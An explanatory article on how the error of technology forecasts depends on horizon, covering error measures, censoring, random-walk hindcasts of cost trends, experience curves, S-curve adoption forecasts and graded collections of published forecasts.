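# Does forecast error depend on horizon in technology prediction?

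## What horizon, error and bias mean, and how they are measured

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and methods people will have and when, how well these will work, and how fast they will spread. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Private companies took it up in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s. The horizon of a forecast is how far ahead it looks. Most people would expect a forecast for next year to be better than one for 2050, and the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) gives the same rule of thumb, that forecasts become more uncertain as the time frame gets longer.

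Patton and Timmermann (2012) point out in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* that, in theory, mean squared error should rise with the horizon if a forecaster uses information rationally and wants to keep squared errors small. Someone who forecasts the 2030 price of batteries in 2029 knows everything she knew in 2020 and more. If the newer information were worthless, she could repeat her 2020 forecast.

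Actual track records show no consistent relationship between horizon and accuracy. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded published forecasts and found the shorter-range ones more accurate. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, scored about 47,500 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record their predictions, and found that those looking more than three years ahead did better than the rest. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found no clear relationship among 743 forecasts by staff of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. These results can all be correct, because the three analyses measured different things on different kinds of question.

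### Planned and realised horizon

Suppose someone predicts in 2010 that a drug will be on sale by 2030, and it goes on sale in 2014. The planned horizon, the time from the forecast to its deadline, is 20 years. The realised horizon, the time from the forecast until its outcome is known, is 4 years.

PredictionBook stores two dates for each forecast, the day by which the outcome should be known and the day on which a user judged it. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav used the judgement date to avoid forecasts with a negative horizon. Dillon, who adapted niplav's code, also counted the days to resolution, while Prieto used the end date written into the forecast. The drug forecast would therefore count as a 4-year forecast in the first two analyses and a 20-year forecast in Prieto's. Sorting by realised horizon moves events that came early into the short-range group. The planned horizon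 is the natural choice for studying how far ahead people can see, because it is the only one the forecaster knows at the time.

Authors use these terms differently. For example, niplav calls the realised horizon "range" and uses "horizon" for the distance at which forecasts become no better than chance.

### Four measures of error

Many technology forecasts name a year. The signed date error is the actual year minus the forecast year, so if a technology was forecast for 1990 and emerged in 1987, the error is −3 years. A positive error means the event came later than forecast, so the forecaster was too optimistic about speed. The absolute date error drops the sign. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) uses both, and takes the midpoint when a forecast names a range of years. The relative date error is the absolute error divided by the planned horizon.

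A second measure, the hit rate, is the share of forecasts a grader counts as correct under a stated rule. For dates, the rule needs a tolerance band, which sets how far from the forecast year an event may fall and still count. The band can be a fixed number of years or widen with the horizon, as in Mullins's rule of plus or minus 30% of the time frame.

Suppose a forecaster typically misses by 2 years when predicting 5 years ahead and by 6 years when predicting 20 years ahead. Does her error grow with the horizon?

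| Measure | 5-year forecast | 20-year forecast | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute date error | 2 years | 6 years | 20-year |
| Relative date error | 40% | 30% | 5-year |
| Band of ±3 years | hit | miss | 20-year |
| Band of ±30% of horizon | miss | hit | 5-year |

Her error triples in years but shrinks as a share of the horizon, and a grader can make either set of forecasts the successful one by choosing the band. The claim that error grows with horizon is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies the measure. All of these measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. A firm deciding when to build a factory needs the error in years. Someone who wants to know whether a 20-year forecast is four times as bad as a 5-year one needs the relative error, though this can be large at short horizons even when the miss is small in years. A one-year forecast that slips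 by a year has an error of 100%.

Other forecasts name a quantity, such as the cost of a solar panel in a given year. Here the usual practice is to compare logarithms:

$$e = \ln(\text{actual}) - \ln(\text{forecast})$$

On this scale, a cost that turns out to be double the forecast gives an error of about 0.69, whether the forecast was 50 dollars or 5,000. Some technologies also have more volatile costs than others. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) therefore normalises the squared errors for each technology's own volatility, so that very different technologies can be pooled to find the average error at each horizon.

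A forecast's error can be measured in quantity or in date, and the conversion between the two depends on how fast the trend moves. If a cost comes in 20% above forecast and normally falls by 2% a year, the forecast was about nine years early. If the cost normally falls by 20% a year, the forecast was less than one year early. A small error in cost can therefore be a large error in date when a technology's cost falls slowly.

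The remaining measure is for forecasts that state a probability. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

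Calibration is narrower. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, the things she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on. She can be well calibrated and still know very little. Prieto gives the example of a person who says of randomly chosen stocks that each has a 50% chance of going up next month. In a flat market that person is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can make money from the forecasts. The person lacks resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. The Brier score equals the miscalibration, minus the resolution, plus $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the base rate, the share of events that happened.

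The base-rate term can distort comparisons between horizons. If half of the short-range questions end in a yes, someone who knows only that rate and always says 50% scores 0.25. If a fifth of the long-range questions end in a yes, someone who knows only that rate and always says 20% scores 0.16. The long-range score is better, although neither forecaster can tell which events will happen. As a partial check, Dillon calculates what a set of forecasts would have scored if perfectly calibrated (0.09 for someone who always says 90%, 0.16 for someone who always says 80%) and compares the actual score with that.

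### Bias and scatter

If one panel of experts makes every forecast 4 years too early, and another makes half its forecasts 4 years too early and half 4 years too late, both have an average absolute error of 4 years. The first panel has a bias of 4 years, so adding 4 years to its next forecast should make it much more accurate. The second panel's errors are scatter with no bias, so the only correction is to widen the range of dates around its forecasts.

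Bias is the average of the signed errors, and it can be near zero even when the errors are large. Mullins found an average signed error of 0.6 years and an average absolute error of 5.4 years among forecasts from quantitative trend analysis whose events occurred. For probability forecasts, bias means that the probabilities are too high or too low on average across many questions, such as an average of 60% for events of which 40% happen.

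The horizon may affect bias and scatter differently. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but that forecasts across their whole collection were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Evidence that long-range forecasts are less accurate is not evidence that they are too optimistic, or vice versa.

### Why short-range and long-range records are hard to compare

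An ideal comparison would vary only the horizon. In real collections of forecasts, the questions vary too, because people ask different things about the far future than about next year. Prieto suspects that Open Philanthropy's staff skipped long-range questions that looked hopeless and so kept the easier ones. The same number of years can also mean different things in different fields. Decisions about software may move much faster than decisions about crop genetics, as the National Research Council notes, so five years can be a long horizon for software and a short one for crop genetics.

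Differences in difficulty can reverse the apparent effect of the horizon. Suppose a forecaster answers a hard question with a one-year horizon, saying 50% at the start and 60% a month before the end. The event happens, so her Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.16. On an easy question with a ten-year horizon, she says 90% at the start and 95% halfway through. That event happens too, so her scores are 0.01 and 0.0025. She improved on each question as the date approached, but her average score is 0.205 on the one-year question and about 0.006 on the ten-year question. A chart of all four forecasts would therefore show accuracy improving as the horizon lengthened. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Dillon thinks it is a very plausible explanation of the PredictionBook result.

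niplav keeps three comparisons apart for this reason: between individual forecasts, between whole questions, and between earlier and later forecasts on one question. Only the last holds the question fixed, and it is also the one that Patton and Timmermann's theoretical argument is about. Unfortunately it needs people to have forecast the same thing repeatedly, and niplav knew of no large dataset of resolved forecasts with horizons beyond ten years.

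The other obstacle is censoring, the missing data on forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known. A 20-year forecast made in 2011 comes due in 2031. Someone grading such forecasts in 2026 can date only the events that have already happened, all of which came at least five years early. The average signed error would be −5 years or lower even if the forecasters were unbiased, so they would look pessimistic. Waiting until 2031 only partly fixes this, because events that are running late will still have no dates.

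Forecasts of the form "X will happen before 2040" have a version of the same problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the reply. The answer has to be yes, because in 2035 a no could not yet be certain. For other questions, only a no can be certain early. Whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, for example, could be settled before 2026 only by her death. In two sets of questions that researchers had used to test language models, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% and at least 10% of the questions revealed their answers in this way. They propose grading only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of grading. A study of horizons would therefore have to leave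 out any forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already come true. This is the right rule, but it removes the most recent long-range forecasts altogether.

Date errors also leave out events that never happen, because those events have no date to compare with the forecast. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, only 236 had an event with a date. Leaving out the rest can distort an average. Among the 58 forecasts that came from expert opinion, the 19 with a dated event had an average signed error of −6.3 years, which makes the experts look far too cautious, but that average excludes the other 39. A hit rate counts a non-event as a miss, so it helps to look at hit rates and date errors together. Neither measure covers a forecast with no deadline, because nobody can ever mark it false.

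### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked into the track record of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he gives seven reasons why he could not learn much from it.

1. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000", from 1972, is either right or wrong. A forecast from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is neither, because it leaves open how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.
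2. Some precise forecasts are still uncheckable, because the figures are missing or the sources conflict.
3. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a poor result for someone who claimed 90% confidence and a fine one for someone who claimed 50%.
4. There is usually no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show whether the forecasts were hard or easy. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess baselines of Fye and colleagues and of Mullins.
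5. The forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. In most cases nobody seems to have planned to check.
6. Very few studies had a design that could show why some forecasts did better than others.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasting that people want to do today, in the type of question or in the training of the forecasters.

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study to get around these problems, but he found its results hard to learn from too. Mullins rejected only 8 of 769 forecasts as too vague to assess. He could verify only 435 of the remaining 761, however, and about four in ten of those 435 required at least moderate interpretation. The political scientist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political judgement came closer to what Muehlhauser wanted, with precise questions and stated probabilities. But when Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the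 ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had.

These seven problems weaken the evidence about long-range forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts themselves are poor. Vague wording, unstated confidence and weak incentives also depend on having a human forecaster, so they don't arise when a formula forecasts a published series of prices.

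## Hindcasts: how error grows when a technology trend is extrapolated

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. The most famous example is the computer chip. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls exponentially with time. Such a trend is easy to extrapolate, and the method is easy to test on past data. For example, you can use the prices known in 1975 to forecast the 1985 price, then compare the forecast with the actual price. A computer can make thousands of these forecasts of past prices, called hindcasts, using the same rule at every horizon.

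In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond of the University of Oxford made 6,391 hindcasts. They also derived a formula for the expected size of the errors at each horizon, so they could compare it with the errors they observed.

### A random walk with a trend

Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. Farmer and Lafond assume that it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

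$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

$\mu$ is the drift, the average yearly change in log cost, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. A drift of −0.1 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The shock $n_t$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $K$, so $K$ measures how volatile the cost is. If $\mu$ is −0.1 and $K$ is 0.1, the log cost changes by between −0.2 and 0 in about two years out of three.

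Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost, so shocks are permanent. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. The older approach was to fit a straight line through the log costs and assume that costs return to the line after any departure from it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

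### Where the error comes from

The forecaster doesn't know the true drift. She estimates it by averaging the last $m$ yearly changes, which is the same as taking the total change over those years and dividing by $m$:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

Her forecast for $\tau$ years ahead extends this trend from today's cost, while the actual cost follows the true drift and picks up a new shock every year:

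$$\hat{y}_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat{\mu}\tau \qquad\qquad y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \tau\mu + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+\tau})$$

Subtracting the forecast from the actual value gives the error $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+\tau})$$

The sum on the right is the accumulated shocks. The shocks are independent and each has variance $K^2$, so their sum has variance $\tau K^2$. Its typical size grows only with the square root of the horizon, because good and bad years partly cancel.

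The other part is the error in the estimated trend. The estimate is an average of $m$ changes, each with variance $K^2$, so its variance is $K^2/m$. The forecaster multiplies this estimate by $\tau$, so the variance becomes $\tau^2K^2/m$. The yearly errors don't cancel, because a wrong slope moves the forecast further from the truth by the same amount every year.

The past shocks that distort the estimated trend are independent of the future shocks, so the two variances add:

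$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the period of data used to make the forecast. At shorter horizons most of the error comes from new shocks, and at longer ones from uncertainty about the trend. More data therefore greatly improves long-range forecasts but barely improves next year's.

In practice, the forecaster must also estimate $K$. Measuring the errors in units of the estimated $K$ raises the expected squared error by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is about 1.1 for 20 years of changes and 2 for five.

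### A worked example

In this example, a technology has $K = 0.1$, its cost falls by 0.1 log units a year, and the forecaster has data on 20 yearly changes. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Horizon | Squared error from shocks | Squared error from trend | Typical error in log cost | Typical error in date | Relative date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 1.0 years | 102% |
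| 10 years | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.39 | 3.9 years | 39% |
| 20 years | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.63 | 6.3 years | 32% |

Dividing the cost error by the yearly fall in cost gives the error in years. At the ten-year horizon, the technology will typically reach a given cost target about four years before or after the forecast date. If the technology costs $100 today, the central forecast for 20 years ahead is about $14, and one typical error on either side gives a range of $7 to $25.

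The absolute error grows with the horizon whether we measure it in cost or in years. The relative date error falls, because it equals

$$\frac{K}{|\mu|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

which shrinks as $\tau$ grows. It doesn't shrink to nothing, though. In this example it can never go below 22%, the share that comes from the uncertain trend.

The error in a forecast date depends more on the ratio $K/|\mu|$ than on either number alone. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster are also more volatile, with $K$ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall. Dates therefore need not be much harder to forecast for volatile technologies such as computer memory than for steady ones such as bulk chemicals. The ratio is about 0.8 for a cost falling by 0.5 a year and about 0.96 for one falling by 0.1. The typical ten-year date error would be 3.1 years for the fast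 technology and 3.7 for the slower one, although the fast technology's error in cost is about four times as large. The ratio is much higher only for costs that barely fall. At 0.02 a year it is about 1.8, and the ten-year date error is nearly seven years.

Converting cost errors into years is an approximation that leaves out an asymmetry. Suppose a forecaster expects cost to fall by 0.1 a year and predicts that it will reach some target in 20 years. If the true fall is 0.08 a year, the technology reaches the target in 25 years, and if it is 0.12, in just under 17. Equal errors in the rate make the technology five years late or about three years early, so the range around a forecast date should extend further on the late side.

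### How well the formula fits

The hindcasts used yearly data, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, on 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules, television sets, beer and many industrial chemicals. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 whose costs were falling by a statistically significant amount. For each technology and every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead.

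Five years is a very short window, chosen because it left more years to forecast. It makes the test hard, because uncertainty in the trend accounts for 80% of the expected squared error in a forecast 20 years ahead, compared with half in the worked example.

The errors grew with the horizon in almost exactly the way that the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond put this down to autocorrelation: a year in which the cost falls unusually fast tends to come before another such year. Part of the effect may come from the data, because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk creates autocorrelation by itself. They extended the model by letting a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next:

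$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Here $v_t$ is the new shock. When shocks carry over, fewer of them cancel, and at long horizons the expected squared error rises by a factor of about $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$. With $\theta = 0.63$ the factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors match the observed ones well at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, though they are slightly too low at one and two years. In the worked example, this change leaves the one-year error at 0.10 but raises the ten-year error from 0.39 to 0.52 and the 20-year error from 0.63 to 0.86. The dates are then typically off by 1.0, 5.2 and 8.6 years, respectively.

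Overlapping hindcasts are not independent, because a forecast from 1980 for 1990 and one from 1981 for 1991 share most of their shocks. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets with the same lengths as the real ones and ran the whole procedure on each. The distribution of the real errors was compatible with the simulations for $\theta = 0.63$, but not for $\theta = 0.25$, and even less so for $\theta = 0$.

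Farmer and Lafond chose $\theta = 0.63$ because it matched the size of the errors. When they estimated $\theta$ directly from the cost series and averaged over technologies, they got 0.25. They therefore fitted the overall size of the errors rather than predicting it. The shape of the error growth is better evidence, because a single value of $\theta$ had to fit 20 horizons at once and could easily have failed. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 may only reflect how hard it is to estimate autocorrelation from short series. It could also mean that the fitted $\theta$ includes the effect of errors with another cause, such as trends that change speed.

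Farmer and Lafond also used the hindcasts to test for bias. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no statistically significant tendency for costs to fall faster or slower than forecast. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, but there are far fewer data at those horizons.

They also forecast solar module prices beyond 2013, and the forecast for 2023 can now be checked. Modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and a fall of 0.10 log units a year puts the central forecast for 2023 at about 30 cents. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a 2023 module cost of 260 dollars per kilowatt, or 26 cents per watt. The two figures use dollars of different years, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap somewhat but leave it small. The forecast succeeded, but the test was not demanding, because the model's typical error for solar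 at ten years is about 0.7 log units, so a price half or twice the forecast would have been unremarkable. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals of the method's forecasts.

### Does knowing production help?

In Moore's law, progress depends only on time. The main alternative is the experience curve, or Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who noticed in 1936 that aeroplanes got cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles, about 23% for solar modules.

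In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six such laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a law based on annual production, and two laws that combined earlier ones. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. One of the combined laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

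For all the remaining laws, the square root of the absolute error in log cost grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of horizon. This curve differs from the random-walk formula and starts higher. Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all the past data, and that line need not pass through the latest cost, where the random walk always starts, so their forecasts could be well off even for the first year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The range widened from a factor of two on either side to a factor of about five.

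An apparent error in a long-range forecast can come from a wrong starting value. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from integrated assessment models, the large simulations of the economy and climate that climate-policy researchers use. For 2040, 85% of the scenarios had solar costs above the median forecast. But many of them started from an outdated figure for the current cost of solar, which was too high. After Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected for this, most of the scenarios were in line with the median forecast.

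Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. They attributed the laws' similar performance to the roughly exponential growth of cumulative production in nearly all their data. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls with every doubling of production also falls by a steady percentage each year, so the two laws give the same forecast.

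The errors behave the same way too. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived the error formula for Wright's law. Let $X_i$ be the growth in log cumulative production in year $i$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the shocks. Then

$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right)$$

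where the first sum runs over the $\tau$ years of the forecast and the second over the $m$ years of data. If production grows at a constant rate $r$, the fraction becomes $(\tau r)^2/(mr^2)$, which is $\tau^2/m$, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 of the 53 technologies. The two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, and Wright's law did only slightly better overall.

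That small advantage also overstates how well Wright's law would forecast in practice, because Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production in every hindcast. Someone forecasting a technology's cost in 2040 would have to forecast production first, which would add error. If business goes on as usual, a plain time trend is simpler and predicts the cost at a given date about as well. Wright's law is more useful to a government that wants to know how buying far more solar panels would affect their cost, provided that production causes the fall in cost.

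Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law should diverge at long horizons, because no technology can expand exponentially forever. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. Solar electricity in 2050 would cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's law with plausible slower deployment. Past data can't show which law is right, because Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies whose production had stopped growing exponentially.

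### Forecasting adoption

How widely people use a technology is a different quantity from its cost, and its errors follow a different pattern. Adoption tends to follow an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, fitted S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested the forecasts on data that they had held back. In their preferred model the growth rate at any moment is

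$$r = k\left(1 - \left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $Y$ is the current level of adoption, $L$ is its eventual ceiling, $k$ is the initial growth rate, and $\beta$, which they set at about 2/3 for every technology, controls the shape of the slowdown.

*A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis (2026), which contains the fuller results, reports that forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead. In a few cases the horizon was as long as a century. When Wagenvoort measures the horizon in years, the error rises at first and then reaches a plateau, which the random-walk formula does not have. The ceiling is a likely reason for the difference, since a cost can go on wandering indefinitely, but once a technology has levelled off, another ten years add little uncertainty.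 Wagenvoort does not claim to understand the pattern fully. When he measures progress by the share of the ceiling reached, forecasts of the middle of the curve are worse than forecasts of the end, and he suspects that flaws in the model and its starting assumptions are partly responsible.

Forecasts made when a technology has reached 50% of its ceiling are far better than those made at 5%, but nobody knows the ceiling while the curve is still rising. Wagenvoort estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast solar output for 2050 with a median of 85 petawatt-hours a year and a 90% interval from 18 to 290, so the top of the interval is 16 times the bottom.

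The usual ways of fitting S-curves are also biased. Wagenvoort shows that they put the ceiling too low, and that this can persist even when 30% of the curve is already visible. Early S-curve fits therefore tend to underestimate how far a technology will spread, whereas the cost extrapolations were, if anything, slightly too optimistic at long horizons. Even among forecasts made by formula, the direction of the long-range bias depends on what is being forecast and how.

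### What the hindcasts leave out

All these tests select technologies in hindsight. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that were not clearly improving, and they judged this on each whole series, including the years they then forecast. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 0.13 log units a year. A forecaster in the middle of such a series cannot know that it will later fail the test. Extrapolation goes wrong when a technology improves for five years and then stalls, and such technologies are the most likely to be missing. Wagenvoort required technologies to have reached at least 80% of their ceiling, which also excludes those abandoned early. Real errors are therefore probably larger than the hindcast errors, and the difference is probably greatest at long horizons, because a trend has more time to fail.

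There is also much less long-range evidence than the figure of 6,391 suggests. A 20-year hindcast with a five-year window needs 26 years of data, and only nine of the 53 series are that long. The series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list allow 121 hindcasts at the 20-year horizon, 54 of them for American milk. The milk series records a measure of performance, as Lafond and colleagues note, rather than a cost. Farmer and Lafond found that their overall results stay much the same when every technology gets equal weight, but the 20-year hindcasts still cover only nine technologies.

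The studies are also not independent of one another. Farmer co-wrote all the cost studies and the diffusion paper, and the three cost papers from 2013 to 2017 drew largely on the same database. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews this research as the work of a single institute over a decade. The database came from published studies of experience curves, which seldom include products that never got cheaper.

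Trends can also change slope. Farmer and Lafond's data contain some clear breaks, whose effects are included in the observed errors, so the method has held up through some of them. But a gradual change can add little error at short horizons and a lot at long ones. For example, Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost of wind power into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper each year, and everything else, mainly installation, which has not become cheaper. Suppose that each part makes up half of a total of 100. The total then falls by about 2% a year at first. Extrapolating that 2% gives 82 after ten years, when the true figure is 84. After 20 years it gives 67 instead of 72, and after 50 years it gives 37 instead of 57, because the turbine cost has almost vanished while the other half of the original total remains. The extrapolation is always too optimistic, and its error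 grows with the horizon even without any shocks. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour.

The most important limit is that a cost curve begins only after the technology exists. The solar series in the hindcasts covers the 34 years up to 2013, but solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. Until a technology has prices, forecasters cannot estimate $\mu$ or $K$, so the formula cannot give even a wide range of dates for its invention.

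## Large collections of published technology forecasts, graded afterwards

People forecast many technologies that have no prices yet, from laser weapons to human hibernation. To find out how accurate these forecasts are, researchers go through old reports, pick out the statements that name an event and a date, and look up what happened.

Much of this evidence comes from one American consultancy, the Tauri Group, which later became part of Bryce Space and Technology. In 2011 it began grading technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Fye and colleagues published the first results, which covered about 300 forecasts. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, its horizon, the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

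*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the hit rates. Forecasts succeeded 38–39% of the time at horizons of both 1 to 5 years and 6 to 10 years, but only 14% of the time at longer horizons. The long-range group stops at 20 years because Fye and colleagues removed longer forecasts as outliers.

Carie Mullins, who co-wrote that paper, extended the project in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012), a report for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, the team reviewed 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts, found 2,092 of them precise enough to assess and verified 1,055. Short-term forecasts again did better than medium- and long-term ones. The sample was more than three times as large as before, which makes a fluke less likely, but this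 is not an independent replication because the same team was extending its own collection. Mullins also tried and failed to predict a forecast's accuracy from its recorded attributes, so the horizon seems to affect average accuracy without being much help in judging a single forecast.

### Forecasts for ten years ahead or more

Mullins's 2018 study for Open Philanthropy covers only horizons of ten years or more. Its 435 graded forecasts come from 16 documents, including a 1964 RAND Corporation survey of experts, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* and two NASA studies of space technology. Fewer than a third of the forecasts are about technology. The rest are about population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

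Here the hit rate did not visibly change with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years (16 of 47), 33% at 11 to 20 years (42 of 128) and 36% beyond 20 years (94 of 260). Mullins tested each group against the others and got p-values between 0.30 and 0.78, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. The ten-year group is small, and its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. The horizon could still have a moderate effect, but a fall as steep as the one from 38% to 14% would probably have shown up.

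Only a minority of the misses were errors of timing. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 152 were hits, 84 came true outside the tolerance band, and 187 had no dated event by the time of grading. Some of those 187 could never have had one. For example, one forecast that Mullins extracted put economic growth in the Near East at 8.7% to 9.0% a year from 1980 to 2000. Actual growth was about 4.2% a year, and the forecast could not come true later because it covered a fixed period.

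For the 236 events with dates, the average absolute error works out at about 6 years, and it seems to grow with the horizon. Mullins compares date errors for short-, medium- and long-term forecasts, presumably the same three groups. Compared with the ten-year group, the average error was 1.75 years larger in the middle group and 3.3 years larger in the group beyond 20 years. That would put the averages very roughly at 4, 5.5 and 7 years.

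These gaps are suggestive at best. The appendix describes them as significant, but the adjusted p-values beside them are 0.10, 0.28 and 0.58. The data also violated the test's assumptions, and Mullins draws no conclusion from the test. Still, flat hit rates alongside growing errors in years are what you would expect from how the study defines a hit.

### What the 30% rule does

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both count a forecast as a hit if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 is a hit if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The margin on each side is nine years for a 30-year forecast and less than four months for a one-year forecast. Mullins took the 2018 study's statistical tests from the earlier defence work, so the 2012 report very probably used the same rule.

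A clear advantage of the rule is that censoring, which distorts the date errors, hardly affects the hit rates. Mullins graded a forecast only after its whole band had passed, so an event that had not happened by the time of grading could no longer become a hit. For example, a forecast made in 1950 for 2005 was too recent to grade in 2018, because its band ran until 2021.

The trouble comes when you compare horizons. Take the random-walk forecaster from the worked example of the hindcasts. If her date errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_\tau$ at horizon $\tau$, her hit rate under the 30% rule is

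$$P(\text{hit}) = 2\Phi\left(\frac{0.3\,\tau}{\sigma_\tau}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives her hit rate if the band is three years at every horizon.

| Horizon | Typical date error | Band under the 30% rule | Hit rate, 30% rule | Hit rate, ±3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 years | ±0.3 years | 23% | over 99% |
| 10 years | 3.9 years | ±3 years | 56% | 56% |
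| 20 years | 6.3 years | ±6 years | 66% | 36% |

Her error in years grows more than sixfold, but her hit rate under the 30% rule nearly triples because the band widens faster than her errors grow. Graders usually know only the year of an event, so they count a one-year forecast as a hit if the event falls in the forecast year, which makes the band about ±0.5 years. The bands at ten and 20 years become about ±3.5 and ±6.5 years. With these bands, her hit rate still rises with horizon, from just under 40% at one year to 63% at ten and 70% at 20.

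Under this rule, if forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead succeed equally often, and the distributions of their errors have the same general shape, the 25-year errors must be about two and a half times as large in years. Mullins's flat hit rates are therefore evidence that errors grow roughly in proportion to the horizon.

In the study by Fye and colleagues, long-range forecasts succeeded much less often than short-range ones, even though they were allowed a wider band of error. Either the date errors grew faster than the horizon, or more of the long-range events never happened, and a hit rate can't distinguish between the two.

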